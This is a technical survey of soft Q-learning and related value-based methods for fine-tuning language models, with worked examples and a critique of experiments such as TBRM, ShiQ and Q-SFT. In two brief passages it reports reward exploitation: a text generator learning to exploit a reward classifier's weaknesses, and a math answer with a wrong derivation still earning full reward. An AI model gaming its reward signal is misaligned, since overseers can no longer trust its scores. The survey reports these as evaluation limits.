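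Leaving out the later penalties changes the optimum. In the two-token example, the best policy for the second letter earns 1.703 on average after b and 1.386 after a. VIMPO's condition therefore holds when the model picks b first with probability 0.58 and produces ba with probability 0.506, whereas the reward-weighted distribution gives 0.5 and 0.4375. The same error occurs in the SARSA update when it omits the penalty for the next action. VIMPO uses the expected reward deliberately, to control where the KL penalty enters, and the paper reports that reducing the penalty sometimes improves reasoning.

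VIMPO also includes a PPO-style update that uses βℓ_t − βKL_t as the advantage. Before clipping and rescaling, this update, averaged over the current policy's choices, follows the gradient that increases the divergence from the reference model. It therefore strengthens the changes that the other part of the loss has already made. This may speed up learning, but it moves the final policy further from the KL-penalised optimum.

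| Method | Source of the value of an unfinished text | True for any parameters | What training has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiQ | the log-sum of the logits minus that of the reference logits | sampling needs only the model's softmax | agreement between states and with the reward |
| KLQ | a value head | the policy is the Boltzmann policy of the Q-values | agreement between states and with the reward |
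| DPO | summed log-ratios, with the prompt's value unknown | the policy is optimal for some reward | agreement of that reward with people's preferences |
| Soft Policy Optimization | summed log-ratios plus an estimated prompt value | the soft Bellman equation before the last token | agreement of the last Q-value with the reward |
| VIMPO | summed log-ratios minus KL terms, plus the mean reward | the step-by-step relation between values | a value of zero after the last token |

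### Next-token models and energies of whole texts

The soft Bellman equation converts a score for whole texts into next-token probabilities. This partly answers the common objection that language models can't plan because they choose one token at a time.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts two ways of defining a distribution over texts. An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, normalises next-token probabilities at every step. A sequence-level energy-based model assigns an energy to each complete text and normalises once, over all possible texts. Such a model can easily express a requirement on the whole text, such as a last line that answers the first, but it is hard to sample from.

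Blondel and colleagues (2025) claim that autoregressive and energy-based models are equivalent. To turn an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, let S(y) be minus the energy of a complete text y, with any reference model included in S. For an unfinished text s, define v(s) as the logarithm of the sum of exp(S(y)) over all its completions, and let the logit of a token be v of the text with that token added. These definitions satisfy the soft Bellman equation at β = 1, so the values of unfinished texts cancel as before, and the product of the token probabilities is exactly the probability that the energy-based model gives the complete text. Conversely, an autoregressive model is already an energy-based model, with S(y) equal to the log-probability it gives y and a normalising constant of 1.

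In the two-token example, the logit for b as the first letter already reflects both its excellent continuation and its poor one. Exact next-token probabilities thus depend on every possible continuation.

This equivalence concerns functions, and a real network may be unable to compute the function it requires. Suppose a prompt contains a logical formula with 50 variables, and a response is correct if it lists truth values that make the formula true. Checking a finished response is easy. But if all correct responses have equal weight, the probability that the first token is "true" depends on how many of them begin that way. There are about 10¹⁵ possible lists, and no known algorithm counts the correct ones efficiently for every formula. A model that answers immediately would have to produce this probability in a single pass. The equivalence therefore shows that next-token prediction does not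 rule out lookahead, but not that any particular model looks ahead.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions training an autoregressive model to imitate an energy-based one, which would move the computation for planning into training. Its own method instead gives the network possible continuations as input for predicting the next token. On several tasks, this method beat ordinary models with more parameters. The paper cautions that on some tasks the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the information in the continuations.

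Summing a model's raw logits along a text also does not generally give an energy for the model's distribution, because adding a constant to all the logits at a step leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model generates two-letter strings from a and b. Both first letters have a logit of 0, and the second letters have logits of (0, 0) after a and (3, 3) after b. The model produces all four strings equally often, but with the summed logits as the score, each string that begins with b would be about 20 times as likely as each string that begins with a. Summing log-probabilities avoids this error.

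*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) introduces E-ARM, which uses the free level, the softmax's "extra degree of freedom", to define an energy and train the network as an energy-based model. The paper reports less incoherent output and less *exposure bias*, which arises when a model trained on human text has to continue its own imperfect text. The tests covered two language tasks and one vision task. ShiQ instead stores soft values in the free level, so a network cannot use the level for both purposes unless the two definitions agree.

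## Instability, missing data and cost in training

Yuan and colleagues suspect that value-based methods are rare for language models because bootstrapping is hard to keep stable at that scale. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods learn from complete returns instead. Bootstrapping carries a final reward back to the prompt slowly. Errors can also grow, targets can become very large, and stored data can leave out the texts that matter most.

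### Errors that add up along the text

Bootstrapping passes the error in each estimate back to the token before it. If every regression leaves an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the errors add up to 20 at the start of a 2,000-token response, even though the reward never exceeds 1. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, but the total is still typically about 0.45.

The harm comes from errors that differ between continuations. If the network overestimates by 0.01 at every token, a continuation that runs 100 tokens longer gains 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

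Random noise in the Q-values also biases the soft value upward, even when the estimates are right on average, because the soft value gives more weight to high estimates than to low ones. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference model and equally good, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At β = 0.1, the soft value is too high by about 0.006 on average. Over two thousand such choices, the error would add up to about 12.5. Most positions in a text have one obvious next token, so the real total would be smaller.

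If the error is a constant 0.01 per token, a discount of 0.99 per token would limit the total error to about 1, but it would also change the target distribution.

### Targets that move with the learner

Errors can also grow from one round of training to the next, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many texts. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and assigns the value w to some unfinished text and 2w to the same text with one more token. There is no reward, so the correct w is 0. If the data contain only the step between these two texts, each round of bootstrapping sets the first text's value to the second's old value, which doubles w. An initial error of 0.01 grows to 10.24 after ten rounds.

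Each regression in this example fits its target perfectly, but raising the first estimate also raises its next target. A target network doesn't solve this, because the error still doubles each time that network is refreshed. It does keep the target fixed between refreshes, which lets the network being trained average out noise.

A target network for a model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 GB of memory, and every training text has to pass through it as well. A KL penalty already requires a frozen reference model, so methods that replace the reference model after each round could use one copy as both the reference model and the target network.

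TBRM avoids the target network by minimising the residual directly, so both sides of the equation change together. In the one-parameter example, the residual is w − 2w = −w, and its square is smallest when w is 0, the correct value. Yuan and colleagues compare direct and iterated training only on their constructed two-response problem, where a frozen value keeps the policy from improving. This comparison doesn't show how often either failure occurs in a real language model.

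Direct minimisation also saves memory because it needs no critic. With a seven-billion-parameter model and one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and completed each step 1.3 times as fast.

The one-step version has its own drawback because it can make a correct estimate worse. If the estimate for the longer text is correct and the one for the shorter text is too low, the gradient raises the shorter text's estimate but also lowers the longer text's, which later training has to correct. A frozen target prevents this because the regression can change only the shorter text's estimate.

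### Very large residuals at low temperature

TBRM's experiments used β = 0.002. With rewards of 0 and 1, the term R/β in the whole-sequence residual f is therefore 500 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each update changes a response's log-probability with weight −f.

At the start of training, the log-ratio is zero, so f is v(x) − R/β, where v(x) is the log-sum of the logits at the prompt. Suppose v(x) is 20, and R/β is 500 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then f is −480 for a correct answer and 20 for a wrong one, so an update raises the log-probability of a correct answer with weight 480 and lowers that of a wrong one with weight 20. Apart from a factor of about 500, this is close to the simplest policy gradient, which multiplies ∇log π_θ by the reward.

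That simple method lacks a *baseline*, an amount subtracted from every reward so that responses below it become less likely. On fresh samples, a baseline affects only the noise in the updates. If the size of ∇log π_θ doesn't depend on the reward, the average squared update is proportional to the success rate p without a baseline, and to p(1 − p) when the baseline is the mean reward. Leaving out the baseline therefore makes the average squared update 25% larger at a success rate of 20%. At 90%, the average is ten times as large, because nearly every answer produces a large update and most of these updates cancel out.

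As the prompt's value adjusts, it starts to act as a baseline. At a success rate of 20%, the mean of R/β is 100. When the value reaches 100, the residuals are −400 for correct answers and 100 for wrong ones if the policy hasn't changed. The correct final value is 500 + log 0.2, or about 498.4, so the logits at the prompt have to rise by nearly 480 in total, although their overall level had no meaning in pretraining.

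Yuan and colleagues list no rescaling of rewards or losses to deal with this, only small learning rates of 2 to 2.5 millionths. The optimiser probably corrects much of the scaling. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a constant factor such as 1/β cancels. Adam doesn't supply a baseline, however. Yuan and colleagues don't report how the prompt values changed during training, and if the values stayed low, their runs were close to a policy gradient without a baseline throughout.

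The KL penalty is also small at this scale, so a training run can end before it has much effect. If training makes a correct response e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as likely as it was under the reference model, the log-ratio is 20, which is 4% of the reward term.

Sampling several responses per prompt provides a baseline immediately. A *leave-one-out* baseline subtracts from each residual the average residual of the other responses, which cancels the prompt's value. With two correct answers out of eight, the starting residuals become about −429 for the correct answers and 143 for the wrong ones. With n responses, each new residual is n/(n − 1) times the original residual's difference from the group average, so squaring it gives the variance loss multiplied by a constant. This loss does not train the prompt's value, but adding a small share of the original squared residual does.

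The residuals are still in the hundreds. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards, would bring them to around 1 in size at any temperature. But the average square of the normalised residuals is then always 1, so the loss can't be used to tell whether the policy is approaching the target. Late in training, the division also magnifies small differences that may be mostly noise.

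A baseline doesn't remove the noise that comes from length. If one token choice out of 2,000 decided the outcome, the other 1,999 contribute only noise to the gradient. Averaging over more responses reduces this noise but requires more generation. Bootstrapping reduces it by giving each token its own target, but brings back the errors described above.

### Random replies and the double-sampling problem

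In conversations and tool use, the next state is random. For a fixed Q-value, averaging the squared residual over the possible next states s' gives

E[(Q − r − V(s'))²] = (Q − r − E[V(s')])² + Var(V(s')).

The first term is the error that training should remove, and the second is the variance of the next state's value. A frozen target network makes this variance a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. Under direct minimisation, the learner can lower the loss by making the values of different outcomes more alike, even when the outcomes really differ.

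Suppose a model asks a user a question, and the reply is equally likely to make the task certain to succeed or certain to fail. The correct values are 0.5 before the reply and 1 or 0 after it. Minimising the squared one-step residuals gives 0.5 before the reply, but 0.75 or 0.25 after it, so the reply changes the learned value by only half as much as it should. More data won't help, because these values minimise the loss even when data is unlimited.

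The *double-sampling problem* is that an unbiased gradient requires two independent replies to the same message, one for the residual and one for its derivative. A simulated user can reply twice, which takes twice the compute, but a stored conversation contains only one reply to each message. Freezing the target instead removes the bias but brings back the problem of moving targets.

For a single written answer, the variance term is zero. Using TBRM on stored conversations would require a different loss or a way to average over replies.

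### Texts that never appear in the data

A loss computed from stored responses can't determine how much probability the other responses should get. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is wrong and earns a reward of 0, the second is correct and earns 1, and the third never appears in the data. Let V be the learned value of the prompt. At β = 1, the whole-sequence loss is zero whenever the first two responses have probabilities of 0.5e^(−V) and 0.3e^(1−V), and the third gets whatever probability remains.

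The third response gets almost no probability if V is 0.27 and 99% if V is 5. Both policies fit the data perfectly and give the first two responses the right relative odds. The third response should have probability 0.13 if it is wrong and 0.29 if it is correct, but the data don't show which it is.

The result of training depends on the initial values and on how the network generalises. If V starts at 5, the residuals are 5 for the wrong answer and 4 for the correct one. The first updates lower the probability of both and shift it to the unseen response. The arbitrary level of pretrained logits can therefore do lasting damage when the data are incomplete.

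Losses on individual tokens have a related problem. If the network overrates a token that is absent from the data, nothing in the data corrects the estimate. When the model generates its own training data, it samples the overrated token and receives a low reward, which corrects the estimate. Underestimates are harder to correct because the model seldom samples those tokens.

Fresh responses therefore only partly make up for missing data. Generating them takes the computation that stored data were meant to save, and on hard problems they may contain no successes. TBRM's guarantee doesn't help here. In the example with three responses, its coverage coefficient is infinite if the network can give the third one any probability.

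### Reweighting the data

Bootstrapping can diverge even when every text appears in the data, if the proportions are wrong. The one-parameter example shows this once it also includes the step from the longer text to the end of the response, where the target is 0. If a fraction q of the data comes from the first step, each round multiplies w by 2q/(4 − 3q). When q is 90%, this factor is about 1.38, and the error grows roughly 670-fold in 20 rounds. With equal proportions, the factor is 0.4, and the error soon disappears. The policy itself would produce equal proportions, because every response that contains the first step also contains the second.

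This is a small instance of a more general mismatch. *Stationary Reweighting Yields Local Convergence of Soft Fitted Q-Iteration* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) analyses it for bootstrapping in which each round fits a new Q-function to targets from the old one. Near the optimum, a small error in the Q-values passes to the targets as γ times its average over the next states and the actions the policy would take there. This step shrinks errors by at least the factor γ when they are averaged over the states and actions the optimal policy visits in the long run, but it can enlarge them when they are averaged over the stored data, because the policy may often visit states that are rare in the data.

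The fix is to weight each squared error by how much more often the current policy visits that state and action than they appear in the data. In the example, this restores the equal proportions. The weights have to change with the policy, but van der Laan and Kallus allow occasional updates and argue that even rough estimates can help. Reweighting is unnecessary if the network can represent the targets exactly in every round. The one-parameter network can't, because its value for the longer text is always twice its value for the shorter one.

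The weighted method provably converges if its initial Q-values are close enough to the correct ones. How close depends on the temperature, the discount, the number of actions and the smallest probability that the optimal policy gives to any action. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that probability is at most 1/50,000. At a temperature of 0.1 and a discount of 0.999, the proof requires the initial Q-values to be correct to within about 4 billionths, even under the most favourable smoothness assumption. The proof doesn't apply when there is no discount, as in most text generation. These conditions are sufficient, so training might still converge without them.

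Van der Laan and Kallus suggest starting at a high temperature, where the region of guaranteed convergence is larger, and lowering it gradually. Each solution is the starting point for the next temperature. They describe their analysis of very low temperatures as preliminary.

In text generation, only one path leads to any unfinished text, so the weights become the importance weights that path consistency was meant to avoid. Reweighting also can't recover a text that is missing from the data.

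### Replacing regression with classification

*Q-SFT* (2024) attributes part of the instability to regression, because the gradient of squared error has no upper limit and the targets keep changing. The method replaces squared error with *cross-entropy*, the ordinary loss for training language models. Its gradient for a logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which never exceeds 1 in size for targets between 0 and 1, whereas a squared loss can produce a residual of 500.

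Let μ be the policy that produced the data and N the size of the vocabulary. *Q-SFT* assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each observed step from s to s' through token a, it computes a weight

w = r + γ max_b p_old(b|s')/μ(b|s'),

where p_old is a slowly updated copy of the model p. It then adjusts p to increase

w log p(a|s) + (1 − w)/(N − 1) · Σ_{b≠a} log p(b|s).

With a weight of 1, this is ordinary training on the observed token. With a smaller weight, the remainder is spread evenly over all the other tokens. If a common token has a probability of 0.6 in the data and a target value of 0.5, its trained probability settles at about 0.3, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the value. Training can therefore start from the pretrained probabilities. Random next states also cause no double-sampling bias, because the weight comes from a frozen copy and enters the loss without being squared.

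Dividing by μ can cause large errors for rare tokens. Suppose every token leads to a reward of 0.5 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The evenly spread remainder gives each token a probability of about 10⁻⁵. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ in the data, the ratio p/μ is then about 100, although the correct value is 0.5. Taking the maximum would select this token and pass the error to the previous step. An implementation has to leave out very rare tokens or cap the ratio.

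The paper proves that, for tokens whose optimal ordinary Q-value Q* is at least 1/(N − 1), p lies between μQ* and Q*. This bound appears to require the same precaution. When it holds, the estimates err on the low side, which protects against overrating tokens that the data barely cover.

Most of the language experiments used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. The comparisons included supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the data; ILQL, an earlier Q-learning method for language models; and prompting GPT-3.5 or GPT-4V. The household figures below are success rates averaged over six kinds of task in a simulated home. On these tasks, the trained methods used the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6.

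| Task | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | ILQL | *Q-SFT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average score | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle, average score | −4.96 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions, average score | −13.2 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Household tasks, success rate | 21% | 14% | 10% | 22% |

On a simulated shopping site, *Q-SFT* scored 0.63, compared with 0.60 for prompted GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for the best other Q-learning method. On two robot tasks, it succeeded in 94% and 64% of 100 runs, compared with 92% and 68% for a Q-learning method designed for robots. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

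The results are stronger evidence for reusing pretrained probabilities than for replacing regression. On chess, Wordle and the robot tasks, the models started from random weights, and *Q-SFT* was clearly ahead of the other Q-learning methods only on chess. Its lead was much larger on the household tasks, which used a pretrained model. In a test on Twenty Questions with a tenth of the data, *Q-SFT* also clearly outperformed ILQL when both used larger versions of GPT-2. But *Q-SFT* differs from ILQL in both its loss and its use of pretrained probabilities, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

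The gains require giving up the sampling guarantee. *Q-SFT* uses the maximum over next tokens instead of the soft value, so it learns ordinary Q-values. Its final policy is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(λp(a|s)), where λ sets how strongly the policy favours tokens with high p, but p isn't the Q-value. Suppose two tokens both guarantee success and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01 in the data. Their values of p are then about the same as those probabilities. At λ = 10, the exponential multiplies the odds in favour of the common token by about 365, whereas a Boltzmann policy would leave the odds between equally good tokens unchanged.

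*Q-SFT* still needs a target copy during training, so its targets keep changing. It also needs both μ and p to generate text, whereas a model trained with TBRM needs only one network.

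## Experiments on training language models

The early experiments used very small models, mostly trained from scratch. Later ones fine-tuned pretrained models with one to seven billion parameters, either on stored responses or on newly generated ones.

### Small models trained from scratch

In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned sequence generators with a KL penalty and, according to Guo and colleagues, sampled tokens from a softmax over learned Q-values. Most other work on text at the time used policy gradients, which almost never worked when training started from random weights, because nearly every sampled text was gibberish and received no reward. Researchers therefore first trained a model to imitate human text, and reward training often added little.

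In 2022, Guo and colleagues used path consistency to train text generators without first pretraining them by maximum likelihood. Their default network had three layers of width 64 and fit on a graphics card with about 12 GB of memory.

One task was to write a sentence that logically follows from, or is *entailed* by, a given one. The training data were deliberately poor. Across the 50,000 sentence pairs, the average probability of entailment was only 50%, and more than two fifths of the pairs were below 20%. The reward was the sum of a classifier's estimate of entailment, the generated sentence's log-likelihood under GPT-2, and its word overlap with the given sentence.

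Imitating these data produced poor results, and using the reward to filter out bad examples helped. Policy gradient training after imitation did better still. GOLD, which trains only on stored text, using importance weights, was hurt by the quality of the data. Soft Q-learning achieved the best combination of entailment and variety. When Guo and colleagues removed the multi-step loss and kept only the one-step loss, performance dropped. This agrees with the earlier argument that bootstrapping carries a single reward at the end back to the first tokens too slowly.

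The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the entailment classifier that supplied the reward also graded the results. A model could therefore score well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. In a separate experiment, a generator trained against another entailment classifier did learn to exploit that classifier's weaknesses.

The tests also used *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and *beam search*, which looks for a single highly probable text. With either method, the outputs no longer follow the distribution the model learned. Guo and colleagues also tuned the overall scale of the reward, which multiplies the GPT-2 log-likelihood as well. If that log-likelihood is a sum over all tokens, a scale of 10 raises GPT-2's probabilities to the tenth power, so the target strongly favours the most typical sentences.

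### Prompts that steer a larger model

In another experiment, the small network wrote prompts for a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. Each prompt had to make GPT-2 write about one of seven topics, such as science, when continuing any of 20 opening sentences. For each candidate prompt, GPT-2 wrote two continuations. A classifier scored their topic, and a language model scored their fluency. Because the continuations are sampled, no gradient can pass from the score back to the prompt, but reinforcement learning needs only the score.

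The comparison included PPLM and GeDi, two methods that intervene in the larger model at every step of generation. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

| Method | Average perplexity | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.07 | 5.58 |
| GeDi | 123.88 | 1.05 |
| Soft Q-learning, prompts of up to 5 tokens | 25.94 | 0.07 |

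PPLM's text was the most fluent, but Guo and colleagues found that prompts gave a better trade-off between fluency and staying on topic. Longer prompts improved topic accuracy but made the text somewhat less fluent, with perplexity rising to 29.10 at 15 tokens. GeDi did badly on two of the seven topics, possibly because its tokeniser split their names in two. The reported times cover generation but not training the prompt-generating model.

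Policy-gradient training produced perplexities of 25.52 with short prompts and 28.71 with long ones, almost the same as soft Q-learning. Soft Q-learning on stored text alone achieved higher topic accuracy than plain imitation of that text. The stored text was noisy, made from sampled keywords, topics and automatic paraphrases, so a method that could distinguish good examples from bad had an advantage.

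At test time, beam search chose one prompt per topic. This is a sensible way to get a good prompt, but it uses soft Q-learning to optimise rather than to sample. *RLPrompt* (Deng et al., 2022) continued this work on finding text prompts with reinforcement learning.

### A test with clean data

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the method could learn from scratch on tasks where good examples are available. On E2E, a benchmark for turning structured facts into sentences, they used BLEU as the reward, which measures word overlap with human-written answers.

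| Training method | BLEU, validation set | BLEU, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45.67 | 41.75 |
| Policy gradient from scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Imitation, then policy gradient with imitation | 49.08 | 42.26 |
| Soft Q-learning from scratch | 47.04 | 41.70 |

Policy gradients scored zero, but that method learned only from its own samples, whereas soft Q-learning also trained on the human answers. The test scores of the three methods that used those answers differ by about half a point. The result shows that soft Q-learning can match imitation from a random start, which is useful mainly when good examples are scarce.

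A second test varied the reward scale from 1 to 1,000. Soft Q-learning was much less sensitive to the scale than the policy gradient, which tended to collapse at unsuitable settings. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing β by 1,000, so an exact sampler's output should change greatly over this range. Stable scores are useful if the only goal is high BLEU, but they aren't evidence that the model samples from the intended distribution.

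### Stored chat responses

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on pretrained seven-billion-parameter models from Cohere. All their language-model experiments used stored data, where soft Q-learning should have its clearest advantage over policy gradients. The single-turn data came from Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless conversations and from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers.

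The ShiQ paper compared ShiQ with three other methods that learn from stored responses. Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) and DPO compare two responses to the same prompt, while DRO, like ShiQ, learns from each response separately. Training lasted one pass through the data. Every 50 steps, a learned reward model scored the trained model's responses to 128 held-out prompts.

On the Anthropic data, ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at similar divergences from the reference model, while DPO and DRO covered a narrower range of rewards. On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched CoPG, and DPO reached similar rewards but with a much higher divergence.

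ShiQ matches CoPG without needing pairs of answers. This is useful because most feedback from real users concerns a single answer, and collecting a second answer to every prompt takes extra work. The result doesn't show that learning a value for every unfinished text improves the final model, since CoPG does as well without them.

ShiQ's lead over DRO is less informative because Clavier and colleagues used a version of DRO that computes a variance instead of training a value network. Richemond and colleagues had already found that such a version does worse when each prompt has only one response. ShiQ also received more tuning on UltraFeedback than CoPG and DPO. Its sweep covered eleven values of β before narrowing to five, while theirs covered five.

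Average reward-model scores can miss obvious defects. In one published example, a user asks for help with a cruel prank call. After both 100 and 600 training steps, all four methods produce responses that continue past the chatbot's reply and include made-up messages from the user. At 600 steps, DRO's response refuses at first but eventually offers to help, while ShiQ's advises against the prank. One prompt isn't enough to rank the methods.

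### Which parts of ShiQ matter

Ablations on the Anthropic data tested ShiQ's components separately. Without the multi-step sum, the method failed to carry the final reward back through the response. Guo and colleagues had found the same weakness in a tiny network trained from scratch, so it appears at very different model sizes.

Removing the shift that corrects the arbitrary level of pretrained logits also lowered the reward. Clavier and colleagues cite the higher loss on held-out data as further evidence for the shift. Some of that difference arises because the shift changes the loss itself, making its initial value zero when there is no reward, so the lower reward is better evidence.

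The version that squares only the mismatch at the prompt, as TBRM does, performed as well as the full method. Fitting the value of every unfinished text therefore seems to bring no measurable benefit for single answers with one final reward, though it is still necessary if those values will be used later.

TBRM has no shift and still trains successfully. A likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues drew new responses at every step, so a wrong level mostly added noise. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same loss, with and without the shift, on both new and previously collected responses.

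### Conversations with rewards along the way

ShiQ should benefit more when rewards arrive during a response, because it can assign each reward to the steps that came before it. Clavier and colleagues first tested this on a grid of 25 squares. In one version, reaching the far corner earned a reward of 7, while in the other, an intermediate square earned 4 and the corner earned 3. The training data combined paths from the optimal policy with random ones.

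With a single reward, ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all learned to reach the corner. With the reward split between the corner and an intermediate square, only ShiQ consistently collected both parts. It found the corner first, which left it about 4 short of the optimum, and then learned to visit the intermediate square.

The language-model test used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns of a conversation. A program checks whether the calls left the system in the right state, so the test uses no learned reward model. ShiQ received more total reward than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG.

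CoPG's loss uses only the total reward of each conversation, but it has the same optimal policy as ShiQ's when the next state is deterministic. ShiQ's advantage must therefore come from how efficiently it learns from limited data. The ablation supports this, since the version with one squared mismatch per turn did as well as the full method, which has one per token. So the gain seems to depend on knowing which turn earned a reward, and values for individual tokens seem to add nothing.

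The dataset had 200 conversations, 160 for training and 40 for testing. If a model succeeds on about half of 40 tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a moderate lead could be due to chance. Clavier and colleagues also chose the best of three values of β for each method without a separate validation set, so each method's score may be partly due to a value that happened to do well by chance.

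### Mathematics with fresh responses

Yuan and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison with current policy-gradient methods. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which already specialised in mathematics, on about 17,400 problems with integer answers. Each run had 760 steps of 128 prompts and used four H100 processors. PPO generated one response per prompt, GRPO generated four, and TBRM was run with both one and four.

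The six test sets range from school competitions to university-level questions. Each score on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23 is an average over 32 sampled answers per problem. On the other three, each model gave one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted average of the six.

| Model and method | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
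|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.0 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 30.8 | 23.8 |
| 1.5B, PPO, 1 response | 11.4 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B, TBRM, 1 response | 13.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO, 4 responses | 13.0 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 71.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
| 1.5B, TBRM, 4 responses | 14.3 | 6.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
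| 7B, untrained | 10.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| 7B, PPO, 1 response | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| 7B, TBRM, 1 response | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| 7B, GRPO, 4 responses | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B, TBRM, 4 responses | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM scores higher than the baseline with the same number of responses in 16 of 24 benchmark results, ties in four and scores lower in four. With one response, it scores lower than PPO on Olympiad problems at 1.5 billion parameters and on AIME24 at 7 billion. With four, it scores lower than GRPO on AIME25 and Olympiad problems, both with the smaller model. Its average score is higher in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.3 points.

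These margins are small compared with the gain from reward training itself, which raised the larger model's average by 16 points with PPO and by nearly 20 with TBRM. The most prominent result, TBRM's 30.5% against GRPO's 28.9% on AIME24, is a difference of about half a problem out of 30. Even with 32 answers to each problem, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.5 points.

The table also has only one figure per cell and no spread across repeated runs, so the order might change in a second run with a different random seed. The consistent direction of the averages is encouraging, but each row's six scores come from the same trained model, and one lucky run could raise several of them together.

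The settings may also have favoured TBRM. Yuan and colleagues used a standard software library's recommended settings for PPO and GRPO, which is a reasonable starting point, but TBRM's learning rate was 2 to 2.5 times as high as that of PPO's policy. The higher rate could explain part of TBRM's faster early progress. They compared TBRM only with PPO and GRPO. The most informative control would be a plain policy gradient with TBRM's learning rate and no clipping, because TBRM on fresh responses is close to a KL-penalised policy gradient.

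### Savings in memory and time

TBRM's speed and memory use are stronger arguments for it than its accuracy. It needed a third less memory than PPO. With one response per prompt, it completed each step 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four, and its average accuracy was only 0.8 points lower with the smaller model and 1.3 points lower with the larger.

Most of that speed comes from generating fewer responses. TBRM is about 1.3 times as fast per step as PPO with one response, so PPO is about 2.4 times as fast as GRPO with four. PPO's average with the larger model is 2.2 points lower than GRPO's. With four responses each, TBRM and GRPO used about the same resources. The experiment fixed the number of steps, so it doesn't show which method would be best with equal computing time.

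### What correct answers can conceal

Yuan and colleagues also found that, with a different prompt format, the smaller model's completed responses grew longer during training. Their published examples show trained models breaking problems into parts, checking results and abandoning failed approaches. Models trained with PPO or GRPO may do the same, so these examples don't show that soft Q-learning caused this behavior.

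One example also shows a limit of rewarding only the final answer. The problem asks for the sum of a set of positive integers, given that exactly 2,024 finite sets have their largest element in it. The model miscounts the sets for each integer, derives an equation with an extra term, and then ignores that term. It still gets the correct sum, 55. A grader that checks only the final answer gives this response full marks, and TBRM, like PPO and GRPO, would make all its steps more likely.

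### Summaries and dialogue

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on two older tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing the final reply in a conversation. For each task, they started from Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with supervised learning on that task's dataset. Learned reward models scored the outputs.

KLQ and PPO did about equally well on the KL-penalised objective and used the same amount of compute per update. When another language model compared pairs of outputs, it consistently rated KLQ's higher. The settings came from a standard PPO implementation, so any bias should have favoured PPO. This makes the result more convincing than if only KLQ had been tuned.

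The theory suggests equal penalised scores, because KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO, but the difference in win rates needs another explanation. A judge can respond to qualities that the reward model misses, such as length or tone, and two policies with the same penalised score can differ in those qualities. KLQ may have a real advantage here, although its loss wasn't designed to produce one.

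KLQ generates new responses in every round, as PPO does. The comparison therefore doesn't test learning from old data, which is the main practical reason for choosing a value-based method.

### Few direct comparisons

Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), by Ji and colleagues, and OREO, by Wang and colleagues, are 2024 methods that also train language models with soft Bellman losses and target multi-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues group the two methods with soft actor-critic because they train a separate value model alongside the policy. Clavier and colleagues add that DQO uses importance weights, which can make its updates noisy. Yuan's and Clavier's groups both developed competing methods, and neither included DQO or OREO in its experiments.

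The studies don't establish which soft Bellman method works best, because they used different models, data, rewards and baselines. TBRM was compared with PPO and GRPO, KLQ with PPO, and ShiQ with methods that train on stored responses. The closest to a direct comparison is an ablation in which ShiQ and its prompt-only version performed equally well, but the same team developed both.

Only ShiQ's language-model tests relied entirely on stored responses, and they did not include a policy gradient method trained on fresh ones. They therefore don't show whether a developer with a large archive of old responses would save enough generation by reusing them to make up for any loss in quality. Finding out would require training the same model on the same problems with both approaches and measuring the total computation used.

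### Distance from the reward-weighted distribution

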